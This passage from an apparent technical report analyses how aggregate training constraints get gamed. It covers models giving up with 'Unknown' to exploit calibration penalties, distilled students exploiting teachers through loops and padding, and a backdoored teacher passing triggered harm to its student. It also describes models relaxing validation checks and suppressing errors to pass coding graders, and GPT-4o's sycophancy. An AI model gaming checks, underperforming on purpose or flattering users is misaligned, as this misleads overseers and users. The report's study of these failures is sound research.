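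Their explanation is that large networks fit the training photos almost perfectly, so error rates in training are near zero for both groups and a constraint that equalizes them is already satisfied. The gap appears on new photos, because the network generalizes less well for one group. Equalizing training errors can't fix that, but anything that makes the network worse overall can narrow the gap, which disappears if the classifier answers at random.

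Zietlow and colleagues generated additional, varied photos for training. With 10,000 training photos, this raised accuracy for the worse-served group slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%. But the gap in true positive rates, a standard measure of unfairness, widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a designer who selected models by that gap would have rejected the model that was more accurate for this group.

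The gains were larger when the researchers divided the full set of 160,000 photos into four groups by gender and correct answer, and generated extra photos for whichever group was doing worst. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap between men and women fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points, while overall accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that leveling down is the predictable result of measuring fairness only as a difference between groups. Comparing gaming rates has the same problem, because a model could equalize them across hard and ordinary prompts by gaming the ordinary ones more. A limit on the gaming rate in the worst group doesn't reward this, although a model could still meet the limit by refusing to attempt anything.

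### Narrow fixes in language models

A more recent study suggests that correcting one bias in a language model often disturbs others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, 2025) applied four techniques to ten models with one to seven billion parameters. Two techniques removed a "bias direction" from the model's internal activations, one edited its weights, and one added an instruction to the prompt. Each run targeted one kind of stereotype (gender, race, religion or profession), and the researchers then measured all four kinds.

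Their main score combines how often the model prefers a sensible continuation of a sentence to an irrelevant one with how close it comes to preferring stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations equally often. The score improved significantly on the targeted dimension in 20.6% of the 160 runs. Of the 480 measurements on other dimensions, 31.5% got significantly worse.

These figures mix displacement with damage to the model, since a loss of coherence lowers the score even if bias doesn't change. On average, targeting stereotypes about professions lowered the score for professions themselves by 3.16 points. But many individual runs did show displacement, with stereotyping falling on the targeted dimension and rising on others. The spillovers looked largest for religion and gender, though those sets have only 78 and 242 examples, so their scores are also the noisiest.

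The stereotype measure is itself a pooled rate with a target of 50%, so a model that always preferred the stereotype for half of the examples and always rejected it for the other half would count as unbiased.

Chand and colleagues edited finished models or changed their prompts, so we can't infer from their results what a parity constraint would do during training. The results do give reason to doubt that a narrow correction to a language model will affect only what it targets.

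### How far the fairness results carry over

In Lipton and colleagues' simulation, training rewarded fairness classifiers for accuracy and equal hiring rates, and using hair length happened to be an easy way to achieve both. The objective did not favor rejecting experienced women. Their rejection was a side effect of optimizing under a constraint that permitted it, rather than the result of a search for loopholes.

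Reward gaming differs from the fairness setting because the gaming itself earns reward. A language model in reinforcement learning learns from its own outputs, so it can find a new trick by chance and then repeat it. A classifier trained on a fixed list of applicants can't change who applies or what evidence an auditor sees. The fairness experiments are therefore good evidence of how much freedom a parity constraint leaves a model, but they may well underestimate how far a model under reward pressure would exploit that freedom.

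Calibration rewards are closer to the case this report is about, because the model controls both its answer and its confidence and gets a higher reward when the two agree.

### Adding calibration to the reward

In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), Damani and colleagues add the Brier penalty described earlier to the reward for correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions.

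The new tasks in the table are six other question sets, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science. The third row adds a second model, trained only to judge how likely the first one's answers are to be correct.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | New-task accuracy | New-task calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
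| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, this is a real reduction in miscalibration with almost no loss of accuracy. But a low calibration error doesn't prove that the model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, as the base-rate forecaster example showed.

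The correctness-only model had a calibration error of 0.37, equal to its error rate, as would be expected if it stated full confidence nearly every time. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. After RLCR, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time, counting ties as half, so RLCR did not simply teach the model to state one number.

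Still, a uniform cut in confidence could have produced most of the improvement. RLCR lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with 62.1% accuracy that always stated 62.1% confidence would score 0.621 × 0.379, or about 0.235. Only the remaining improvement of about 0.025 requires telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The calibration error alone makes the method look more informative than it is.

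Calibration transferred only partly to new tasks. The error of 0.21 is less than half of the correctness-only model's, but still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidence in competing answers added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but often to more than 100% on unfamiliar tasks, although at most one answer could be correct.

Training on mathematics gave similar results. Compared with correctness-only training, RLCR lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7%. On new tasks, calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.25 and accuracy from 52.5% to 50.9%. One variant began with supervised training on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. It had the best calibration error on new tasks, 0.18, but its accuracy there was 43.8%, below the 47.8% the model scored before any of this training. Damani and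 colleagues suspect that the supervised stage made the model forget some of what it knew.

The reward seems to matter more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. On HotpotQA, asking the model rewarded only for correctness to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without that analysis and used fewer than half as many tokens.

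### When giving up earns more than trying

RLCR depends on the right balance between its two terms. Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct, the model states that confidence honestly, and the Brier penalty has weight k. The expected reward is then

p − k · p(1 − p)

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence always earns 0. With k = 1, as shown earlier, an honest attempt earns p², so giving up never earns more. With k = 2, an honest attempt earns p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.3, an honest attempt earns 0.09 with k = 1 and −0.12 with k = 2.

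*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models find this exploit. The table gives the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random. Questions count as harder if the removed paragraphs were relevant.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
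|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty (k = 1, as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty (k = 2) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers to easy questions and more than half of those to hard ones. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. In this case, the model had learned to exploit the reward by giving up, which suppressed learning, mainly on the hard questions. The logarithmic penalty, which has a higher threshold for giving up, did more damage.

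If the relevant paragraphs are missing, a user might well prefer "Unknown" to a guess, and Tan and colleagues leave open how a reward should treat such cases. But the model also gave "Unknown" for easy questions that it could have answered.

The model didn't always learn the exploit. On BigMath, a set of math problems, the double penalty barely changed accuracy, even on hard problems that the model solved only about 32% of the time. On DeepMath-103K, another math set, accuracy fell to almost zero at every level of difficulty. Both runs gave the model an incentive to give up, so a run without visible gaming doesn't show that a reward is safe.

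With RLCR's own reward, which uses a single Brier penalty, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of correctness-only training on all four datasets, and the model was well calibrated on BigMath. This is useful support for the original result because Tan and colleagues used a smaller model than Damani and colleagues and added new datasets.

A reward that never favors giving up can still hinder learning. Tan and colleagues prove that several rewards have this property, including one that combines features of the Brier and logarithmic scores. That reward worked on most datasets, but on DeepMath-103K it cut accuracy on easy problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. One possible reason is that it gives little credit for attempts that are unlikely to succeed. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns 0.05 on average, compared with 0.3 under a reward for correctness alone, so the incentive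 to improve on hard problems is weak even though giving up is never better.

In both calibration studies, each question had a set answer, so the models couldn't become better calibrated by choosing easier things to claim. But a model writing a biography or a research summary could leave out every doubtful fact, state the obvious ones with high confidence, and meet a calibration target with an accurate but nearly useless text. A test for this would have to measure how much the model claims as well as how often it is right.

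## Experiments in which a student matches a teacher's distribution

Distillation aims to fix every relation between a model's outputs, whereas a parity or calibration constraint fixes only one. In its pure form, it trains a student model only to produce each possible output as often as a teacher model does, with no reward for correct or helpful answers. The teacher supplies the target proportions, so nobody has to choose them. If the student matched the teacher perfectly, every measurable rate, including the gaming rate, would be the same in both models. Real training only approaches this match and measures it on a limited set of texts, so a student can score well without becoming as good as its teacher.

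### Two directions of KL, and a score for each token

Let p_T and p_S be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the next token after the same text. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so there are two ways to compare them:

forward KL = Σ p_T · log(p_T / p_S)

reverse KL = Σ p_S · log(p_S / p_T)

Forward KL is large if the student rarely writes something that the teacher often writes, such as one of two methods that the teacher uses equally often. Reverse KL, the form used in the KL penalties described earlier, is large if the student often writes something that the teacher rarely writes, such as nonsense that the teacher writes one time in a million.

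| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one method 99% of the time and the other 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Uses both methods equally but writes nonsense 10% of the time | 0.11 | 1.06 |

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher computes how probable each token was, given the text before it. The advantage of the token y_t is

a_t = log p_T(y_t | s_t) − log p_S(y_t | s_t)

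where s_t is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, its advantage is −2.3, and training makes it less likely. Averaged over the tokens the student might write at that point, the advantage equals minus the reverse KL. This average is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions agree.

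The method is popular because it takes little compute and little new code. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) cites results from the Qwen team, whose student scored 74.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Code that already penalizes KL divergence from a reference model only needs the teacher substituted for that model.

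Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", in the sense that a low value always means the student's behavior is probable under the teacher. But the teacher computes each token's probability given the text the student has already written. In one example, a student answers a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher assigns low probability to the phrases that begin the mistake, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the preceding text.

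### An oracle, a teacher and a student

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, asked whether a student can learn to exploit its teacher's flaws. They defined teacher hacking as the student moving closer to the teacher but further from the true target during training. They measured distance to the target using a third model, an oracle, which stands in for the truth as the gold model does in RLHF experiments.

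The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, with 3 billion parameters. The main teacher had 800 million parameters and the student 250 million, and both first learned from a set of the oracle's answers. After that, the student learned only from the teacher's full next-token probabilities. The researchers then measured both distances on prompts kept out of training.

With a fixed dataset, the teacher wrote one answer to each prompt in advance, and the student trained on those same answers up to 50 times. On news summaries, the student's distance to the teacher kept falling, from roughly 13 nats to 9. Its distance to the oracle fell and then rose, though only within a range of about one nat, around 19. The same reversal appeared in translation and instruction following. The reversal isn't ordinary overfitting, because then the student would also have moved away from the teacher on new prompts.

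The effect did not occur when either the teacher or the student wrote new answers for each batch; both distances kept falling. Stopping after one to three passes through the fixed data also avoided it. When the student wrote only 10% of the batches, its distance to the oracle leveled off instead of rising, and at 50% the effect disappeared.

To test whether diversity was responsible, Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of answers constant but used half or a fifth as many prompts, with two or five answers to each. Students trained on the less diverse datasets matched the teacher about equally well but were further from the oracle, which represents true quality. The pattern held for summaries and instruction following but not for translation, where the sentences were already short and similar. A plausible explanation is that repeated training makes the student learn the details of particular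 answers, while varied data averages those details out.

The study also found a warning sign of hacking that doesn't require an oracle. With fresh data, the distance to the teacher fell as a power of training time, which is a straight line on a log-log plot, but with fixed data the curve departed from that line when hacking began.

### What a good match passes on

Fresh data cannot bring the student closer to the truth than the teacher is. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) studies a theoretical model in which the teacher misses part of the task, and finds that the student's error in imitating the teacher keeps falling after its error on the true task stops falling.

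*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a deliberate version of this problem. The teacher had a backdoor that made it behave harmfully whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger, and some training prompts contained it. The student learned the harmful behavior on prompts with the trigger but became better at refusing harmful requests without it. This is displacement to other cases, and someone measuring the refusal rate only on ordinary prompts would have seen just the improvement.

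### Agreement through repetition

The 2026 studies found a different failure: students adopt habits that their teachers rarely show. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without instruction training, on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of answers containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterward. In one case, the student repeated the same fluent paragraph about logarithms 399 times, until it ran out of space.

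The teacher's scores did little to discourage looping. The researchers took loops from the student's answers and varied how many repetitions they showed both models. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between the models by a factor of 63. After so many repetitions, both models predicted that the pattern would continue. When the researchers cut off looping answers and let the teacher finish them, it continued the loop in 93% of cases.

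A loop can therefore give a poor answer a low mean KL per token. Suppose a student writes 200 tokens with a mean KL of 0.3 nats and then repeats a sentence for 6,800 tokens at 0.0004 nats each, the median that Yu and colleagues measured in one loop. The mean over the whole answer falls to 0.009 nats, although the total rises slightly, from 60 nats to 63. The empty replies in Cohen and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect on the average.

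Training doesn't correct loops because the KL inside them is low, but this doesn't explain why loops become more common. They may become more common because the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student to continuing a loop. If the student continues with probability 90% at each repetition, a loop has a 0.003% chance of lasting another 100 repetitions. If training raises the 90% to 99.9% to match the teacher, that chance rises to 90%.

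### Padding an answer or cutting it short

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, found that answer length can distort the score even without exact repetition. Suppose the reasoning in an answer takes T₀ tokens, whose advantages add up to A_core, and the student then adds filler until the answer is T tokens long. The average advantage is

ā = A_core/T + ((T − T₀)/T) · ā_filler

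where ā_filler is the average advantage of the filler. If 200 tokens of bad reasoning have a total advantage of −100, their average is −0.5. With 3,800 tokens of filler averaging −0.01, the new average is

−100/4,000 + 0.95 · (−0.01) = −0.0345

The average has improved by a factor of more than 14, while the total has worsened from −100 to −138.

The opposite trick is to stop early. If the first 20 tokens of an answer are a stock opening with a total advantage of +2, and the next 180 tokens total −38, the full answer averages −0.18 per token and the opening alone averages +0.1. Whether stopping early helps depends on whether the score counts the token that ends the answer. If it does, and the student stops there half the time while the teacher would do so once in 10,000 times, that token has an advantage of −8.5 and the short answer averages −0.31, which is lower than the full answer's average.

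Wang and colleagues observed both patterns. In one pair of models, answers grew until they reached the length limit and accuracy collapsed. In another, the student ended up writing only very short, safe openings. The average advantage rose in both cases.

The formula proves that the average can rise without better reasoning, but not that training pushes the student to raise it. In the update that Wang and colleagues describe, each token has its own advantage, so a filler token gets no credit for diluting earlier mistakes. Dilution may still do harm indirectly, because when training averages over the length of an answer, the filler in the example reduces each bad token to a twentieth of its former weight, and training corrects the mistakes much less.

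### Which answers the teacher scores highest

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, examined the teacher's scores before training. They sampled answers from the student, ranked them by average advantage and divided the ranking into ten equal groups.

With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, answers in the groups with higher advantages were shorter and more often correct. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, answers became longer and more repetitive as advantage increased, and the highest group contained almost no correct answers. Training then made the student produce more of whatever its teacher scored highly.

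| | Accuracy | Cut off at the length limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student after training | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The Qwen3-4B teacher never wrote severely repetitive answers itself, so inspecting its output would not have shown how it would score the student's repetitive answers. The loss and the average advantage settled smoothly in both runs, so the training curves didn't show the collapse either. A weak KL penalty toward the starting model didn't prevent it.

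The ranking fits the results of Yu and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues. Most advantages in such a run are negative, so an average near zero is relatively high. A long loop averages near zero because both models predict almost every token in it.

Wang and colleagues checked the teacher's scores more directly by subtracting the average advantage of wrong answers from that of right ones. The most accurate of their four teachers, a version of Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO, consistently gave wrong answers the higher advantage, and its student did worst. It is unclear how badly that student did, because the paper reports accuracy near 2% on AIME 2025 in one place and 13.5% for apparently the same setup in another.

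A teacher's scores therefore seem to be useful for some students and misleading for others. JustRL-1.5B was trained with reinforcement learning from the same model its student started from, so the two wrote similarly. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also finds that closeness depends on both the teacher and the student. One of its teachers was about 4.6 times as far from one student as from another. But closeness measured on the student's own text can mislead in the same way as the training score, because loops make any pair look close.

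### Why student-written text helped in one study and hurt in others

Tiapkin and colleagues found that training on text generated by the student prevented teacher hacking. In the later studies, the student generated all of the text and some runs still collapsed, although the experiments differ in several ways.

| | Tiapkin and colleagues | Studies that found collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Forward KL, with checks on reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence | Reverse KL |
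| Estimate at each position | Teacher's full next-token distribution | The one token the student wrote |
| Who writes the context | Teacher or student | Student |
| Longest answer in training | 80 to 256 tokens | 7,168 to 16,384 tokens |
| Starting point | Both models trained on the oracle's answers | Often a base model with a very different teacher |
| Sign of gaming | Growing distance to the oracle | Loops, answers cut off or cut short, wrong answers |

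The direction of the KL alone can't explain the difference, since Tiapkin and colleagues also trained on student-written text with reverse KL and saw no hacking. But Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that a reverse-KL step toward a better teacher can make the student worse.

Suppose excellent, mediocre and bad answers earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The student gives them with probabilities of 1%, 89% and 10%, for an average reward of 0.455. The teacher's probabilities are 60%, 1% and 39%, for an average of 0.605. An idealized reverse-KL step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by (p_T/p_S)^0.1 and rescales. Bad answers rise from 10% to 16%, excellent ones only from 1% to 2%, and the average reward falls to 0.429. A forward-KL step of the same size would raise it to about 0.470. The reward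 would recover if training continued until the student matched the teacher, but the student might develop a bad habit first.

The estimate at each position matters more when the models are far apart. The full distribution shows which tokens the teacher gives high probability, while a single sampled token shows only whether the student's choice was good. Yu and colleagues looked at positions where the teacher's most likely token wasn't among the student's top 16. The student gave that token a median probability of about 0.0002, so it would take almost 5,000 samples to produce it once. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) adds that when a token has almost no probability under the student, an update barely changes that probability, even if the update favors the token.

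Most on-policy methods also score each token without considering its effect on later tokens. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which training this way converges to a reward of 1/3, while training that credits early choices for their later effects reaches 2/5. The same problem arises with the first tokens of a loop, because most of the harm comes later. Tiapkin and colleagues' experiment used summaries of at most 128 tokens, which leave little room for that harm to accumulate.

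Student-written text can also be new without being diverse, and Tiapkin and colleagues found that diversity was what mattered. In Cui and colleagues' collapsed run, the student generated new data at every step, but its answers to each problem became far more alike during training, and by the end much of the data repeated the same few habits.

The two lines of work also measure agreement on different texts. Tiapkin and colleagues' main measure, forward KL, uses answers written by the teacher, so a student can't improve its score by changing the context. The later studies found that the score on student-written answers improves when those answers become easier to predict. Developers could run both measurements, since a student that agrees with the teacher only on student-written text is suspect.

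No experiment has varied all these features one at a time. The evidence is strongest for the starting point, because Cui and colleagues changed only the student's initial weights. With the same Qwen3-4B teacher, a student first trained on worked examples never collapsed.

### Limiting extreme penalties

Several remedies limit the size of a token's advantage. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it one in a million, its advantage is −13.1. Such tokens are rare, but in Yu and colleagues' training, the 1% of tokens with the most negative advantages contributed nearly half of the total gradient.

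Hard clipping replaces any value beyond a chosen limit with that limit. Log compression replaces a with sign(a) · log(1 + |a|). Hellinger shaping, which Yu and colleagues apply to tokens that the student overuses, replaces a with 2(e^(a/2) − 1), which is never below −2. This formula follows from the Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions.

| Original advantage | Clipped at −5 | Log compression | Hellinger shaping |
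|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.41 | −0.44 |
| −13.1 | −5 | −2.65 | −2.00 |

Wang and colleagues tested the first two on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Teacher | No limit | Clipping | Log compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B trained with GRPO | 28.1% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO | 26.7% | 28.1% | 26.8% |

The gains are modest, and neither method is better with both teachers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a distant teacher's extreme scores are mostly noise, which clipping discards and log compression partly keeps. They report that these methods eliminate length exploitation, and clipping did produce shorter answers than standard training. But limiting individual advantages doesn't change the averaging formula. If none of the 200 bad tokens in the padding example has an advantage below −5, clipping at −5 leaves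 both averages unchanged.

According to the survey, clipping the log ratios delayed the transfer of the backdoored teacher's harmful behavior in some settings but didn't reliably prevent it as training continued.

### Teaching the tokens the student never tries

Another remedy trains the student directly on the teacher's preferences, so the student doesn't have to sample the right token first. Yu and colleagues take the teacher's 16 most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. They then train the student to match these probabilities at the 20% of positions where it gives those tokens too little probability. Their full method, TIDE, also applies Hellinger shaping at the 20% of positions where the student most overuses a token, and ignores positions where the models already agree.

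The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the Qwen3-8B teacher, averaged over nine benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard on-policy distillation | 6.9% | 22,400 |
| Only the tokens with the largest mismatch | 14.6% | 29,700 |
| Largest mismatches with Hellinger shaping | 18.6% | 23,600 |
| Only the teacher's top tokens | 18.3% | 13,900 |
| TIDE | 20.3% | 7,300 |

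Standard distillation did not change accuracy. GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no teacher reached 16.3%. TIDE also reduced the share of responses without a final answer from 65.5% to 5.4%. Since the teacher itself continues most loops, the top-token training probably helps mainly by keeping the student from entering them.

Measuring accuracy alone would have missed some of the looping. When Yu and colleagues cut the weight of the top-token training to a quarter, accuracy was still 20.1%, but the average response length rose to 26,900 tokens and the number of responses without a readable answer rose from 706 to 5,510.

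For a student that started close to its teacher, TIDE improved accuracy only from 45.7% to 46.7%. Yu and colleagues tested only these two student-teacher pairs, both on mathematics, and they assume the teacher gives reliable guidance at each position.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation*, use the teacher's top tokens wherever the student's own token has a zero or negative advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. After a brief warm-up on worked examples, standard distillation lowered accuracy from 36.5% to 34.8%, while their method raised it to 43.1%. After a longer warm-up, standard distillation raised accuracy from 45.9% to 49.3%, and their method raised it to 53.4%. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the asymmetric method scored 18.3%, slightly below TIDE, and produced even shorter answers.

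### Removing bad text from training

Cui and colleagues kept the teacher's scores unchanged but excluded every answer that reached the length limit from the student's training. With the Qwen3-4B teacher, the student began to degenerate as before but then recovered, and its average accuracy on four competitions rose from 10.2% to 13.2%. By then, only about a tenth of its answers still contributed to training. The student that started from worked examples reached 16.4%.

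Ignoring long answers produced a similar gain with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, 2.6 points, but only half a point with an 8-billion-parameter one. The filter also addresses only one symptom, since it would discard answers that loop until they reach the length limit but keep the short, unfinished answers that Wang and colleagues observed.

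## What developers report from production training

An experiment can isolate the effect of one constraint, but developers training commercial models usually change several things at once, rarely repeat the run with each change removed in turn, and choose which results to publish. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of what happened in a run than of what caused it. The accounts also show which aggregate constraints developers use at scale, and many developers no longer use the KL penalty.

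### Training without a KL anchor

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, traces the change. The first researchers to apply RLHF to language models treated KL divergence as a true aggregate constraint. They chose a target value and let a controller adjust the penalty's weight:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 15, the excess is 50%. The limit caps this at 20%, so β rises by 2%. Later developers mostly switched to a small fixed β, such as the 0.05 in the open-instruct training code.

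Several recent recipes for training agents have no penalty. The GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, don't include a reference model. Lambert and his coauthors tried a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Some of the lost reward could have come from gaming, so it is unclear whether the penalty was harmful.

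Lambert also argues that verifiers are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models, which makes the penalty less necessary. The closed form partly supports dropping the penalty, since with a pass-or-fail verifier no value of β changes the gaming fraction on a prompt at the optimum. But models can still game verifiers, as the Qwen-Turbo figures showed, and a penalty can slow training enough that the model never finds an exploit.

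Developers still find KL divergence useful as an alarm. According to Lambert, a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

The limits that have replaced the penalty address a different problem. In a large run, the model that generates an answer is often several updates older than the model that learns from it. Long tasks make the mismatch worse. In TMax, instability increased when an agent took more than 10 turns and was absent with fewer than five. Developers therefore restrict how far the model in training can drift from the model that generated the data.

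Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a production training run for two models, the larger with about a trillion parameters. The training objective has no KL term. Instead, Xiaomi initially ignored any token whose probability had changed by more than a factor of five in either direction since the model wrote it. Xiaomi then adjusted these bounds to keep the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, within a normal range.

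Limiting how much each update can change the model slows change but doesn't keep the model close to its starting point. If each update doubled the odds of a shortcut, ten updates would multiply those odds by 1,024. Entropy, which measures how varied the outputs are, is also an aggregate statistic, but a normal value doesn't show which behaviors make up that variety.

### Penalties that depend on the group or batch

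Xiaomi also penalizes long answers relative to other answers to the same prompt. If enough of a prompt's 16 attempts succeed, a chosen percentile of the successful attempts' lengths becomes the reference length ℓ*. A successful attempt of length ℓ then loses

X · clip( (ℓ/ℓ* − 1 − δ) / (s − δ), 0, 1 )^γ

where X is the maximum deduction, δ is the tolerated excess, s is the excess at which the deduction reaches its maximum, and γ controls how steeply it grows. The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1.

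Suppose X is 0.5, δ is 0.2, s is 1.2 and γ is 1. With a reference length of 40,000 tokens, a successful attempt of 68,000 tokens is 70% over the reference and loses 0.25. A successful attempt of 88,000 tokens or more loses the full 0.5. Failed attempts lose nothing, and prompts with low pass rates are exempt, which leaves the model free to explore hard problems.

This rule sets no fixed length, so the reference length changes with the model's own attempts. That could penalize honest answers if gamed ones are shorter. For example, copying a published fix may take 20,000 tokens where an honest repair takes 68,000. If enough attempts copy the fix, the reference length drops to 20,000 and every honest repair loses the full 0.5. Gaming could also raise the pass rate on a hard prompt enough to activate the penalty. Both problems occur only if the grader misses the shortcut.

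Another rule handles malformed tool calls and formatting errors. Training ignores the tokens that contain the error when the attempt has a positive advantage, and penalizes them more heavily when the advantage is negative. Xiaomi then rescales the other tokens so that the batch's total positive advantage and total negative advantage each stay unchanged.

Suppose the attempts with a negative advantage contain 1,000 tokens at −0.5 each, and 100 of those tokens contain errors. Doubling the penalty on those 100 would change the total from −500 to −550. Multiplying the penalties on the other 900 by 0.889 brings it back to −500. Xiaomi keeps the total fixed because too much negative pressure can make entropy grow out of control. The rule fixes a statistic of the training signal but sets no target for how often errors occur.

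Xiaomi reports that the length penalty improved generalization and curbed growth in output length, although total token use still generally rose during training. Its published comparison covers a different component, an online grader that ranks passing solutions to coding tasks and shifts positive advantage toward the better ones. In a smaller run without this grader, answers quickly grew longer and more of them hit the length limit. With the grader, the pass rate kept improving through step 52 while answer length grew only gradually.

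The grader also sets the reward of a confirmed hack to zero, which penalizes single outputs. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the main run, or about 500 of the 25,088 attempts in each step. Xiaomi had also removed leaked solutions from the training environments and trained the model on corrected examples of its own hacking, so nobody can tell which defense kept the share low.

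The grader's definition of a hack also doesn't cover all gaming. The grader confirms a hack when there is evidence that the attempt relied on an external or leaked answer. Xiaomi's audits found that models trained without the grader increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation checks and changed configurations specifically for the evaluation, none of which requires a leaked answer.

### Equal treatment of opposing requests

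In November 2025, Anthropic released a test of political even-handedness that includes a parity target. The test pairs prompts that approach a topic from opposing political sides, such as requests for essays supporting and opposing a tax increase. Anthropic said a model should treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

Comparing responses pair by pair closes one loophole in pooled parity. Suppose a model writes good essays for the left and poor ones for the right on half the topics, and does the reverse on the other half. Average quality is the same for both sides, but every pair fails the comparison.

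Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) gives scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A model could score well by refusing both sides of every dispute, so the refusal rate also matters. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives refusal rates of 3–5% for Claude models, near zero for Grok 4 and 9% for Llama 4.

A model can also avoid a request without refusing it. Claude graded Anthropic's main test of political bias, and Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts as a check. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. If training rewarded high scores from a grader with this weakness, the model could learn to give polite, empty answers.

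According to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, Anthropic's training rewards responses that are closer to a set of desired traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. The reward applies to single responses, while the paired test measures the result of that training. Claude's score is therefore evidence about training on traits and doesn't show whether a parity constraint would work. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes an evaluation meant to both "test and train" its models, so its measure is closer to the training process.

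### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

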